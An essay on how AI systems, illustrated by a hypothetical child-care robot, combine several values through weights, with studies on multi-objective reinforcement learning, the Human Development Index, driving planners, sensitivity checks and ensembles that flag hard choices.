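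Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how much this matters when machines learn by trial and error. (MORL is short for multi-objective reinforcement learning.) In one of their two environments, a submarine looks for treasure. The more valuable treasures are farther away, and each step costs a point, so there is a trade-off between treasure and time. There are ten undominated solutions, and most of them resemble the fruit in that no weights favour them. Shah and Jeewa compared three methods, averaging the results over ten trials:

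- A weighted average, which they trained separately with 11 different sets of weights, found 2 of the 10 solutions. These were the two extremes.
- The Chebyshev method, trained with the same 11 sets of weights, found 3.
- Pareto Q-learning, which doesn't combine the objectives and instead keeps track of many undominated solutions at once, found 9.

The Chebyshev method measures how far each score falls short of an ideal, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is 10 on both dimensions and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 5 for the sweet, 5 for brushing and 3 for the fruit, so a robot using this method would choose the fruit.

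The weighted average's result is what the mathematics predicts. The Chebyshev method's poor result is more surprising, since its formula can favour balanced solutions. Shah and Jeewa report that both methods found more solutions during training and then lost them. In their other environment, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes, the weighted average found three more solutions than the Chebyshev method. A formula that can select balanced options in theory may therefore not help much in training. Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle that environment's larger number of situations. Where it does work, somebody still has to choose among the solutions it finds.

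Defenders of adding can reply that if someone prefers the fruit, the scores are wrong. Perhaps the first few points of pleasure matter more than the last few. If the designers replace each score with its square root, the sweet gets 3.16 and 0, brushing gets 0 and 3.16, and the fruit gets 2 and 2. The fruit then wins at every weight on pleasure between 0.37 and 0.63. Decision analysts already know that the scores people naturally give may not add up correctly. So the example shows that designers can't use just any plausible scores and fix the result by choosing the right weights, but it doesn't show that a sum of suitable scores would fail.

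### Good on average

Instead of fruit, the robot could offer a sweet on some evenings and toothbrushing on the others. Over time the child would average 5 for pleasure and 5 for health, which is better on both than fruit every evening. If only the averages matter, the weighted sum gave the right result by excluding the fruit.

Whether a minimum should apply to each evening or only to the average depends on the value. A minimum health score of 3 for each evening rules out the sweet, which scores 2. A minimum of 3 on the average allows it if another evening is spent playing, which scores 6, because the two evenings average 4. Averaging is probably fine for teeth, but it would make little sense for deciding whether to leave a child alone by a busy road, because looking after her carefully tomorrow doesn't make up for an accident today.

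In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) studied this difference in Craftax, a computer game in which an agent gathers resources and tries to survive. In one version, killing harmless creatures such as cows was an easy way to get food but counted as a violation. An agent without ethical training averaged 37.1 points and killed at least one harmless creature in 95% of episodes.

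Singh and colleagues trained agents in four ways. The first group lost points for each killing, and in some versions the episode ended after one or more violations. The second maximised a weighted sum of the game score and the penalty for killing. The third had a limit on the average number of killings, which the training enforced by raising or lowering the penalty. The fourth was allowed a set number of violations per episode, and once an agent exceeded it, its game score for that episode counted for almost nothing.

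Judged by average score and average number of violations, no method did better than the others. All of them had to give up about 16% of the score to bring killings close to zero. The researchers then compared three agents with similar average scores over about 2,400 episodes each:

| Training | Average score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
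|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one killing per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the weighted sum killed almost twice as often on average as the agent with the budget, so some of the gap between the first and last rows was to be expected. The agent with the limit on the average is a fairer comparison, because its average score and killing rate nearly matched those of the agent with the budget. It broke the budget three times as often, but still rarely. In another version of the game, where the violation was cutting down too much wood, the difference was much larger (55% of episodes against 10%), but one of the training runs in that version failed. The study used only three runs per setting and a single game.

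As expected, agents trained to respect a limit in every episode do so more reliably than agents trained on averages. The more useful finding is that the averages alone would not reveal this difference. Singh and colleagues accept that averages are the right target for some things, such as a power budget, where overuse on one occasion can be made up on another.

Their rule also uses a weight. Within the budget, the agent loses 1 point for each killing. The researchers set this penalty by hand, below the roughly 2.5 points that a killing earned in the game, so that the agents would have some reason to use their budget.

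### Multiplying instead of adding

Designers who want to favour balanced options can use a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

total = pleasure^(weight on pleasure) × education^(weight on education) × health^(weight on health)

The weights again add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Play gets the cube root of 6 × 5 × 6, which is 5.65. The sweet gets 0 because it scores 0 for education. In the example with two dimensions, the fruit gets 4 and both the sweet and brushing get 0, so the fruit wins whatever the weights, as long as neither weight is zero. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines its dimensions this way, with equal weights.

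In a geometric mean, a point counts for more on a dimension where the option scores low. With equal weights and scores of 6 for pleasure and 5 for education, a gain in education must be about 0.83 times as large as a small loss of pleasure to make up for it. If the scores are 9 for pleasure and 1 for education, a gain about 0.11 times as large is enough. This fits the intuition that a child who has had plenty of fun all day but learned nothing should do some learning next.

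But the geometric mean also has some implausible results. A nap might score 4 for pleasure, 0 for education and 9 for health. Its geometric mean is 0, so the robot would prefer a miserable afternoon that scored 1 for everything. If the designers add one point to every score, the nap's mean becomes 3.68 and the miserable afternoon's becomes 2, so the robot would prefer the nap. A geometric mean therefore makes sense only if a score of 0 marks a real and disastrous absence of something. Having no education would be a disaster over a whole childhood, but not over an afternoon.

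A geometric mean can miss balanced options too, because it ranks options the same way as a weighted sum of the logarithms of their scores. If the sweet scored 10 and 1, brushing 1 and 10, and the fruit 3 and 3, the fruit would still be undominated. But whatever the weights, either the sweet or brushing would get at least 3.16, which is more than the fruit's 3.

### When one value changes another

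All these formulas assume that the designers can score pleasure, education and health separately and that the scores mean the same thing in every situation. In a 1988 article, *The Additive Fallacy*, Shelly Kagan criticised a similar assumption in moral philosophy. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. If one case is worse, they conclude that the factor makes the same difference everywhere. Kagan pointed out that this follows only if each factor contributes separately to the total. For example, killing usually seems worse than letting someone die, but the difference may disappear if the person who dies is an attacker and the other is acting in self-defence.

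The robot's designers could easily make this mistake. They might compare two card games that differ only in how much the child enjoys them, find that the more enjoyable one is better, and give pleasure a positive weight. But if the child is teasing her little brother, enjoying it more doesn't make the afternoon better and may well make it worse. With that positive weight, the robot would still prefer the afternoon when she enjoys the teasing most.

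In 1903, G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic. For example, he thought a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and mere awareness has little value either, but awareness of a beautiful object is very valuable. Something similar may be true of a child who enjoys learning. Suppose a dull lesson scores 2 for pleasure and 8 for education, a cartoon scores 8 and 2, and learning a song scores 5 and 5. With equal weights, each averages 5. But many parents would think learning the song is best, because the child enjoys the learning itself.

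Moore thought that the parts keep their own value in every whole, so designers can represent his view by keeping the scores and adding a term for the combination. If they add 0.05 × pleasure × education, the lesson and the cartoon each get 5.8 and the song gets 6.25. Decision analysts use terms like this when additive independence fails. This gets harder with more dimensions, because each combination might need its own number. Three dimensions have only four combinations, but ten have 1,013.

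Jonathan Dancy went further than Moore. He argued that a reason for an action in one situation may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another, a view called holism about reasons. For example, if the robot promised the child a game only because she threatened to hit her brother, the promise may give it no reason to play. Dancy also noticed that some facts affect the strength of a reason without being reasons themselves. If the child has spent the morning at the dentist, that isn't a reason to give her a treat she won't enjoy, but it may strengthen the reason to give her one she will.

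A designer might reply that the robot should score harmless pleasure instead of pleasure. The child's enjoyment of the teasing would then score 0, and the weight could stay the same. This works for the teasing, but whoever decides which pleasures are harmless then makes most of the moral judgments, and the next case may need another exception. The designer could also point out that holism doesn't rule out formulas. A computer can follow the rule "pleasure counts unless it comes from someone else's suffering", which makes pleasure matter in some situations and not in others. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have defended general moral principles against Dancy in this way. Holism is a problem for fixed weights on simple scores, but it rules out formulas in general only if the exceptions are endless, which examples can't show.

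### Machines that reason case by case

Some researchers have tried to build machines that respond to reasons instead of adding up rewards. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People may block its way or fall into the water, where they will drown unless the robot rescues them. Dargasz objects to giving the robot rewards for rescues and penalties for pushing people off, because those numbers would determine how it resolves every conflict. The robot would push someone off whenever the expected reward for a rescue was greater than the expected penalty.

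Her robot works as follows:

1. It notices facts that matter morally, such as that someone is in the water.
2. Rules link each fact to an obligation, such as the obligation to rescue that person.
3. If the robot can't meet two obligations at once, an order of priority decides between them.
4. Separate components make the robot comply. One could block moves that would push someone off the bridge, and another could carry out rescues.
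5. A "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the robot, corrects it in particular cases. The robot then adds a missing rule or changes a priority.

A child-care robot could learn in the same way. If it kept tidying while the child cried, a parent could tell it that crying was a reason to stop, and it would add that rule. The parent wouldn't have to say how many toys on the floor are as bad as a minute of crying.

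The robot learns its priorities from cases, but those priorities may be the same in every case. Dargasz counts this as an advantage, because the robot will treat two situations alike if the morally relevant facts are the same. But she also observes that people's intuitions about the bridge depend on how likely the robot is to push someone off, how badly this would hurt them, and whether it could still make the rescue if it waited. A robot with a fixed priority for rescues will ignore these factors unless it has further rules about them.

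*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* uses a medical robot to show how uncertainty complicates a ranking of principles. If the robot knows all the facts, its principles first rule out the forbidden options, and it then picks the most useful of the rest. For example, it must answer an urgent request, but it must recharge if the request is minor and its battery is too low for the return trip. In practice, the robot knows only how likely each request is to be urgent. The paper therefore proposes giving each principle a number for its relevance, so that the strength of a reason depends on both this number and the probability.

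Suppose the battery is low, there is a 20% chance that a request is urgent, and the robot multiplies probability by relevance. If the principle about urgent requests has a relevance of 10 and the principle about recharging has 4, the reasons have strengths of 2 (0.2 × 10) and 3.2 (0.8 × 4), so the robot recharges. If the first principle has a relevance of 20, its reason has a strength of 4 and the robot answers the request. The ranking is the same in both cases, but it doesn't determine how much more relevant the first principle should be. The paper leaves this to the designers, who can let many lower principles outweigh a higher one, or let a tiny chance of an emergency override everything else. The ranking has then become a set of weights, and the second choice has the same problem with tiny risks as strict priority.

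Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, criticise giving values a fixed relative importance. (Metanormative theory studies the structure of normative domains such as morality and self-interest, and RL stands for reinforcement learning.) They discuss a design that has a separate reward for each value and ranks the values strictly. They prefer it to a single reward, which allows an action to be good in only one respect. Smoking a cigarette is good for the smoker because of the pleasure and bad for him because of his health, and one number can't express both. But they object that the ranking stays the same in every situation. If someone can save a drowning child only by breaking a promise to meet a friend for dinner, the child's welfare matters more than the promise, but they say the promise might matter more in other situations.

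This example counts against a strict ranking, but not clearly against fixed weights. If breaking the promise would only save a child from getting wet shoes, the same weights could favour keeping it, because much less of the child's welfare is at stake. To show that the weights themselves change, a critic needs two cases with the same amounts at stake but different answers. The child with a fever is a better example, because her parents' exchange rate between pleasure and education may change when she is ill.

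Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that reasons are just numbers that can always be added up. The promise to the friend is still a reason even though the child's life outweighs it, which is why the friend is owed an apology. A robot that promised the child a game and then had to put her to bed with a fever should perhaps apologise too. The total score doesn't show whether an apology is due, but the separate scores behind it might. This is an argument for keeping those scores after the robot has decided. Knoks and Slavkovik don't claim that their criteria should be decisive or offer a rule for combining reasons to replace addition.

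### Principles written in words

Designers could also give the robot its principles in ordinary language, such as "Look after the child's health, but let her have treats within reason." A robot that can interpret this doesn't need a list of weights. It can consider the dentist, the fever and the little brother without a separate rule for each, and parents can read the instruction and argue about it.

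But the words "within reason" still imply a trade-off. Even precise principles can contain numbers that are easy to overlook. For example, the rule that MedEthEx learned about patients who refuse treatment equates harming the patient "at all" with "severely" reducing the patient's welfare. On the program's scale, "at all" means a score of −1 or worse and "severely" means −2. The rule therefore sets a stricter threshold for harm than for lost benefits.

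A machine may also fail to notice that two of its principles conflict. Bao and colleagues gave four language models 91 requests in which values conflicted, people could reasonably disagree, or important information was missing. By the researchers' standards, the models handled the difficulty properly in only 13.7% of their 364 responses, for example by recognising the conflict or asking for the missing information. Counting partial successes raised this to 27.2%. The requests were artificial, and the researchers present the test as a demonstration rather than a measure of how often models fail in general. But it gives some reason to doubt that a machine with good principles will tell anyone when it trades one value for another.

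Parents can work out the weights implied by the robot's choices, as they could for a robot that follows a list of rules. Suppose that on ordinary days it acts as if pleasure had a weight between 0.53 and 0.60, like the robot that refused the sweet but allowed the birthday cake. If it gives the child a sweet that scores 8 for pleasure when the child is ill, but not one that scores 7, the implied weight on those days is between 0.69 and 0.82. The written principle lets the robot change its weights to suit the situation, which a fixed formula couldn't do. But the robot is still trading pleasure against health and education in both cases, and parents who read only the principle would not know at what rate.

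## How much the choice of weights changes the decision

Designers don't need to find the right weight on pleasure if every weight a sensible parent might choose leads the robot to do the same thing. When the choice is between play and a sweet, the robot plays at any weight below 0.6, so it makes no difference whether a designer picks 0.2 or 0.4. If most choices were like this, it wouldn't matter much that the weights are arbitrary.

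### When different weights give similar answers

Some of the best evidence that weights matter little comes from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 article by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. It covers five studies in which people predicted something from several measurements, such as a student's grades from test scores and ratings by other students. Dawes and a colleague compared these predictions with weighted sums of the same measurements.

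They tried weights inferred from the judges' predictions, equal weights, and the weights that best fitted the outcomes. They also tried 10,000 random sets of weights for each study, requiring only that each measurement counted in the right direction. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| Prediction | Judges | Judges' weights | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
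|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Formulas using the judges' weights beat the judges, probably because a formula applies the same weights every time. But random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, and equal weights did better in every study. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information.

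The best-fitting weights have an unfair advantage, because the researchers calculated them from the same cases they were predicting. Dawes also gives results for four of the studies in which researchers fitted the weights to some cases and tested them on others. Equal weights then did better in three. The exception was the study of neurosis and psychosis, which had 861 patients and so plenty of data to fit. (The two rows about grades concern the same 90 students, so the evidence is a little thinner than it looks.)

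Equal weights do well because sums with different weights usually agree with each other. Suppose one designer scores options by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y have the same spread. If the correlation between X and Y is *r*, the correlation between the two totals is

(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

If X and Y are unrelated, this is 0.80. The table shows what happens at other values. The last column assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution.

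| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the totals | Pairs of options that both designers rank the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 67% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 50% |

Students with high test scores tend to have good grades too, so roughly the same students rank highest whichever measure counts double. But if options that score well on one measure tend to score badly on the other, the weights matter a great deal. At a correlation of −0.8, the two designers agree only about half the time, as they would if one of them chose at random.

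### Why the robot is a harder case

Dawes could check the predictions against the grades the students later got. We have no comparable measure of how good an afternoon was for a child overall, so we can't check whether equal weights predict it well.

Dawes did consider cases without a measurable outcome. An admissions committee might want to know which applicants will fulfil themselves professionally, which nobody can define precisely or measure. He suggested adding up the scores anyway, because the committee knows that ability and past achievement count in an applicant's favour. This would be reasonable for the robot if correct weights existed but nobody knew them. But if no exact weights are correct, equal weights can't be approximately right in the way that a prediction can.

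The agreement between different weighted sums depends on the dimensions not conflicting much. The robot's dimensions do conflict, because the sweet is better for pleasure and worse for education and health. The agreement may therefore not carry over to the robot, even though it doesn't depend on having an outcome.

This conflict also arises outside this example, because once the robot has discarded every dominated option, the remaining ones are good in different ways. Dawes mentions a similar effect in university admissions, where the measurements tend to be negatively correlated among accepted students, since a student with poor grades probably got in because of high test scores.

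In one of Dawes's examples, equal weights helped settle a conflict over values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that was more likely to stop a person from shooting back, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers which dimensions mattered, which were stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. They then asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on each one. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. This led them to a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three dimensions, and the city council accepted it.

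The case for replacing the old bullet didn't depend on the weights, since any positive weights would favour the new one. But Dawes notes that eight bullets were undominated, and choosing among those did require weights. The experts' ratings for injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights on the three dimensions put about two thirds of the weight on avoiding harm. If the policymakers had treated harm as one dimension, equal weights would have given it half.

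### What the Human Development Index says a year of life is worth

The Human Development Index is a much larger example of averaging unlike things. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990 to compare countries' health, education and income. The index scores each from 0 to 1 and weights them equally. In *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2018) review the long argument about this choice. One critic wanted more weight on income because money gives people more choices, but accepted that any particular set of weights was hard to justify. Another thought UNDP had picked the weights likely to cause the least disagreement.

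Until 2009 the index was an ordinary average of the three scores. In 2010 UNDP switched to a geometric mean, so that a high score on one dimension would no longer fully make up for a low score on another. The weights stayed equal, but the gain in one dimension needed to offset a loss in another changed considerably.

The economist Martin Ravallion worked out the new rates in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) by asking how much extra income per person would keep a country's index the same if its life expectancy fell by a year.

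| Country | Income that makes up for a year of life | Share of average income |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $0.51 | less than 0.3% |
| Liberia | $5.51 | 1.7% |
| Richest countries | about $9,000 | about 10% |

According to the index, a policy that shortened lives in Zimbabwe by a year would count as progress if it raised annual income by 52 cents per person. In the index, a year of life is worth over 17,000 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest, although average income is only 460 times as high. Switching to the geometric mean lowered this value in all but eight of 169 countries.

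This happens because a geometric mean responds to percentage changes in each score. Zimbabwe's income score was close to zero, so an extra 51 cents raised it by about the same percentage as an extra year of life raised the health score. The index also uses the logarithm of income, so a dollar counts for more in a poor country. Under the old average, only this made the money value of a year of life differ between countries, and an extra year added the same amount to the index everywhere. *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality* reports that the economist Anand supported this equal treatment, objecting that a year of life should have the same value in a rich country and a poor one.

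Francisco Rodriguez, who defended the index, replied that these money values were irrelevant to it and shouldn't have been calculated. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion found this puzzling because Rodriguez also criticised the old index for its constant trade-offs, which would make no sense if trade-offs were irrelevant. Rodriguez's reply might be acceptable if people only used the index to draw attention to poor countries. But the robot's designers can't give the same reply, because the robot acts on its scores and will make whatever trade-offs they imply.

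Fixing an index's exchange rates may make its rankings worse. Ravallion proposed replacing the existing index with one of a family of alternatives. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, agrees that the alternatives have more sensible exchange rates but argues that the existing index ranks countries more sensibly. He then shows how to build an index that avoids the assumptions behind both problems. This gives designers a reason to check both the exchange rates and the choices they lead to.

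### How many rankings survive other weights

Ravallion's figures show that the index makes some strange trades. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) examined how often different weights would change a ranking. They used the 2004 scores of 177 countries, when the index was still an ordinary average. Of the 15,576 pairs of countries, 69.8% stayed in the same order whatever the weights, because one country scored at least as high as the other on all three dimensions. When each weight could vary only between a quarter and a half, the share rose to 91.8%.

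These percentages may understate how much the weights matter, because they include many easy comparisons, such as those between very rich and very poor countries. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of the 45 pairs stayed in the same order under all weights, and 21 did so when the weights varied between a quarter and a half. The robot's choices are probably more like those between the top ten. If its designers added hundreds of terrible options to the test, its decisions would look less sensitive to the weights, but the choices it actually faces would be just as sensitive as before.

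The size of a lead is also a poor guide to whether different weights would reverse it. In the 2004 index, Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia scored higher than Sweden on every dimension, so no weights could reverse their order. But Canada scored higher than Ireland on health, and it would overtake Ireland if health got an extra 0.1 of the weight, taken equally from education and income.

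Foster and colleagues propose a measure that distinguishes these cases:

robustness = lead with the original weights / (lead with the original weights + the other side's largest lead on any one dimension)

For Ireland and Canada, the robustness is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.037), or 0.14. For Australia and Sweden it is 1, because Sweden isn't ahead on anything. In the robot example, the play option leads the sweet by 2 points with equal weights, and the sweet's largest lead on any one measure is 3 points, on pleasure. The robustness is therefore 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.4, so designers can move up to 40% of the way from equal weights to any other set of weights without changing the result. If they shift weight only to pleasure, the choice switches when its weight reaches 0.6, up from a third.

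The main reason so many country rankings hold when the weights change is that health, education and income tend to rise together. Health and education alone put about 78% of pairs of countries in the same order. Fewer rankings hold in the Environmental Performance Index, which compares countries' environmental policies. When Foster and his co-authors grouped its data into two dimensions, 47.4% of pairs kept their order under all weights. With six dimensions the figure was 4.2%, and with ten it was 1.5%.

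Dividing a broad dimension into parts can reveal conflicts between the parts. If the robot's designers replaced health with separate scores for teeth, fitness and sleep, they would probably find that more of its choices depended on the weights. Those choices would have depended on weights before too, but the designers would have set those weights when they combined teeth, fitness and sleep into one score. Adding dimensions does not by itself make more choices depend on the weights, because listing a dimension twice and splitting its weight between the copies changes nothing.

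Seth and McGillivray applied a similar test to changes over time in 123 countries. They varied the weights on health and education from 0.1 to 0.7 and the weight on income from 0.05 to 0.8. Measured by the geometric mean, 116 countries improved between 1980 and 1985, and 82 of them did so under every set of weights. Only 36 countries improved under every set of weights in all six periods up to 2013. Improving in all six periods is a demanding standard, but many reports of steady progress apparently depend on the weights UNDP chose.

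### Weights in driving software

Self-driving cars already use weighted sums to make decisions. As Wang describes, the planning software compares possible paths many times during a journey. It scores each path by adding weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, energy use and staying in the middle of the lane, and the car follows the path with the lowest total. Engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios. Much of the research on these planners examines how sensitive the planners are to the weights and looks for ranges of weights that work reliably in many driving conditions.

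Test scenarios are good for rejecting bad weights, such as those that make a car brake so gently that it hits things or so readily that it never gets through a junction. But many sets of weights may pass all the tests and still lead to different driving. Wang says nobody claims the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. He also mentions the argument that the real ethics of self-driving cars lies in the small risks of ordinary driving.

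A car can also vary its path by a few centimetres, so almost any change in the weights changes what it does. Suppose that it is overtaking a cyclist and leaves a gap of *d* metres. The risk to the cyclist falls as the gap grows, and the inconvenience of moving over rises. A very simple cost might be

cost = (weight on safety / *d*) + (weight on progress × *d*)

The cost function is lowest when *d* is the square root of the ratio of the safety weight to the progress weight. With equal weights, the car leaves a gap of 1 metre. If the engineers double the weight on safety, it leaves 1.41 metres.

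The wider gap is only 6% worse under the original weights, but it cuts the cyclist's risk, as this formula measures it, by 29%. A change in weights can therefore matter a lot to one of the people affected even when it barely changes the total. An engineer who looked only at the total might conclude that the exact weights hardly matter.

### Running a sensitivity check

Designers can find out how much their own weights matter with a sensitivity check, which recalculates the decisions with other weights. For the robot it could go as follows:

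1. List the options the robot will really choose between, and fix the scale for each dimension.
2. Agree on the lowest and highest acceptable weight for each dimension.
3. Calculate the totals at the corners of this range, which are the most extreme sets of weights it allows.
4. See which choices stay the same at every corner, and find the switching points for the others.
5. Repeat the check with different scores and a different formula.

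A weighted sum changes linearly with the weights, so an option that scores highest at every corner also scores highest everywhere in between. Checking the corners is therefore enough. If every weight must lie between one sixth and one half, the corners are the six ways of assigning weights of one half, one third and one sixth to the three dimensions. The table compares play with four alternatives.

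| Alternative to play (pleasure, education, health) | Play's smallest lead | Play's largest lead | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuit (8, 0, 2) | 1.17 | 3.50 | always plays |
| Sweet (9, 0, 2) | 0.67 | 3.33 | always plays |
| Birthday cake (10, 0, 2) | 0.17 | 3.17 | always plays |
| Dancing (8, 3, 6) | −0.67 | 0.67 | depends on the weights |

The designers don't need exact weights to decide about biscuits and sweets. They should look more carefully at the decision about the cake, because a slightly higher limit on pleasure would change the result. The decision about dancing depends on whether pleasure or education has more weight, but both activities are fairly good for the child, so a mistake probably wouldn't matter much.

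A check like this can show that a disagreement about weights makes no difference to a particular choice. Even people who think no exact weights are correct can then agree that the robot shouldn't hand out the biscuit. Designers can also use the check to see which weights are worth measuring more carefully.

But the result depends on the range, and choosing the range is a value judgement. If the limits were 0.1 and 0.7, the sweet would win at some corners. A weight also has meaning only relative to its scale, so two parents who agree on a range may still disagree about which trades to allow.

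Step 5 matters because a check that varies only the weights leaves every other choice untested. Seth and McGillivray mention a study of the 2002 Human Development Index that varied the weights, the scales and the formula together, and found that nearly 75% of comparisons between countries could be reversed. Varying the weights also can't reveal a dimension that the designers forgot. If the robot has no score for whether the child sees her friends, it may recommend an afternoon alone with the robot under every weighting.

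It also helps to report what happens on each dimension, not only which option wins. Wang describes a study of sharing out donated livers in the United States, where sending organs farther gives sicker patients a better chance of getting one but increases the risks of transport. The researchers simulated hundreds of possible rules and recorded the deaths, the differences in access between regions and the distances travelled under each. The robot's designers could do the same by simulating a month of afternoons at several weights and counting the sweets, the new words and the hours of exercise. Parents may have an opinion about how many sweets their child eats even if they have none about whether pleasure should have a weight of 0.5 or 0.65.

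## What a machine should do when no weighting is uniquely right

Parents who have reviewed a month of simulated afternoons may still have no view about whether to give pleasure a weight of 0.5 or 0.65. If no exact weight is correct, more simulations won't help them find one. Suppose the designers accept this and treat every weight on pleasure from 0.5 to 0.7 as permissible, with education and health sharing the rest equally. The robot must still choose how to respond when the child asks for a sweet.

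### Why an optimiser misses hard choices

Wang thinks current AI agents can't detect when they are in this position. Their designers build them as optimisers, which take options and objectives and return the best option. Like a weighted average, an optimiser gives each option a single score, so it can't represent a hard choice.

A list of undominated options doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones or from ties. One shopper may be exactly indifferent between Wang's two bundles of apples and oranges, while another can't rank them. Both bundles are undominated for both shoppers, so a machine given only the list can't tell the shoppers apart. Signs of uncertainty don't help much more, because a machine may give two actions equal probability either when it lacks information or when the actions are equally good.

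A chatbot can say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang doesn't count this as recognising a hard choice, because he thinks a language model predicts text and isn't weighing real options. His argument seems less convincing when the model then books the flight itself, and parents may not care how a robot arrives at a warning if the warning is reliable. His practical objection is stronger. To learn which choices are hard, a model would need examples from people who can tell a hard choice from a tie or from plain uncertainty, and few people have practised this.

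Wang says that three problems follow. One, which he calls blockage, is that designers who want a machine to respect several values have to give it exact weights, although no exact weights are correct. This can happen even without disagreement or doubt. If a panel of ethicists were all certain that any weight from 0.5 to 0.7 is acceptable, a robot with a weight of 0.55 would still misrepresent their view.

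Another problem is that people may be wary of a machine that makes every choice easily, just as they would be of such a person. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother, who needed him. If the student had found this choice easy, we would think something was wrong with him.

Finally, unreliability affects machines that learn from people's choices. A booking for Lisbon instead of Barcelona looks the same whether the traveller prefers Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and then formed a preference by thinking it over.

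It is less clear how much harm this does in the child-care example. A robot with a weight of 0.55 plays with the child, which is permissible. It goes wrong only if it tells the parents that playing is better, or fails to ask them when they would have wanted a say. Wang accepts that people have long let ordinary software make choices without expecting it to notice the hard ones. He thinks the problem gets more serious as machines become more general and less supervised.

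### Several sets of weights at once

Wang's proposed solution uses Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that a choice is hard when permissible rankings disagree about it. In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that vote on an answer. Wang replaces the vote with a requirement of unanimity. For the child-care robot, it might work like this:

1. The designers make five copies of the scoring formula, with weights on pleasure of 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7.
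2. Each copy scores the options.
3. If one option comes first in every copy, the robot takes it.
4. If the options tie in every copy, the robot treats them as equal.
5. If different copies put different options first, the robot flags the choice as hard.

| Alternative to play | Copies that favour play | Copies that favour the alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet scoring 7.5 for pleasure | 5 | 0 | the robot plays |
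| Original sweet, scoring 9 | 2 | 2 (and one tie) | flag |
| Tastier sweet, scoring 9.2 | 2 | 3 | flag |
| Dancing (8, 3, 6) | 0 | 5 | the robot dances |

The robot still raises the flag when the sweet gets slightly tastier, as it should if the choice is hard. But if the robot has to choose between the original sweet and the tastier one, all five copies give the tastier one a higher score, so it raises no flag even though the totals are close.

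Wang's proposal is conceptual, and he has not tested whether it is technically feasible. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. The arithmetic is simple with three scores, but a real robot might need several trained models.

The designers would also have to decide how many copies to use. As in the sensitivity check, copies at the two ends of the range, 0.5 and 0.7, are enough to detect a conflict, but they can miss an option worth considering. A cartoon that scored 7.5, 3 and 4 would beat both play and the sweet at a weight of 0.6, but not at either end of the range. With only two copies, the parents would hear about play and the sweet but not the cartoon.

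The ensemble also provides no check on whether its range is right. If the designers had started the range at 0.62 instead of 0.5, the robot would give the child the original sweet without raising a flag.

Engineers already use robust optimisation, a family of methods for making decisions that remain acceptable across a range of weights. Wang distinguishes his proposal from these methods because they assume a correct but unknown set of weights. The calculations may be similar, but the robot has a reason to look for more information only if there are correct weights it doesn't know.

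### After the flag

The simplest next step is to toss a coin. Laitinen and Sahlgren think this is worth a closer look, because the robot could treat both options as good enough, pick one and move on. According to Wang, random picking is fast, takes few resources and may be fairer. He accepts it for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but thinks it would be unfitting for Sartre's student, who must choose between going to war and staying with his mother. Deciding about a sweet is more like choosing a holiday than deciding whether to go to war, so a coin seems acceptable for a single afternoon.

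*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) excludes random policies, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. For each possible outcome, its planner checks whether another action was foreseeably less likely to violate a moral theory. If so, the outcome is grounds for regret, and the planner picks the action with the lowest probability of leading to regret. For example, a company that sells a beauty product instead of researching a drug may regret missing the chance to save lives. If it researches the drug and fails, it has nothing to regret, because it accepted a reasonable risk.

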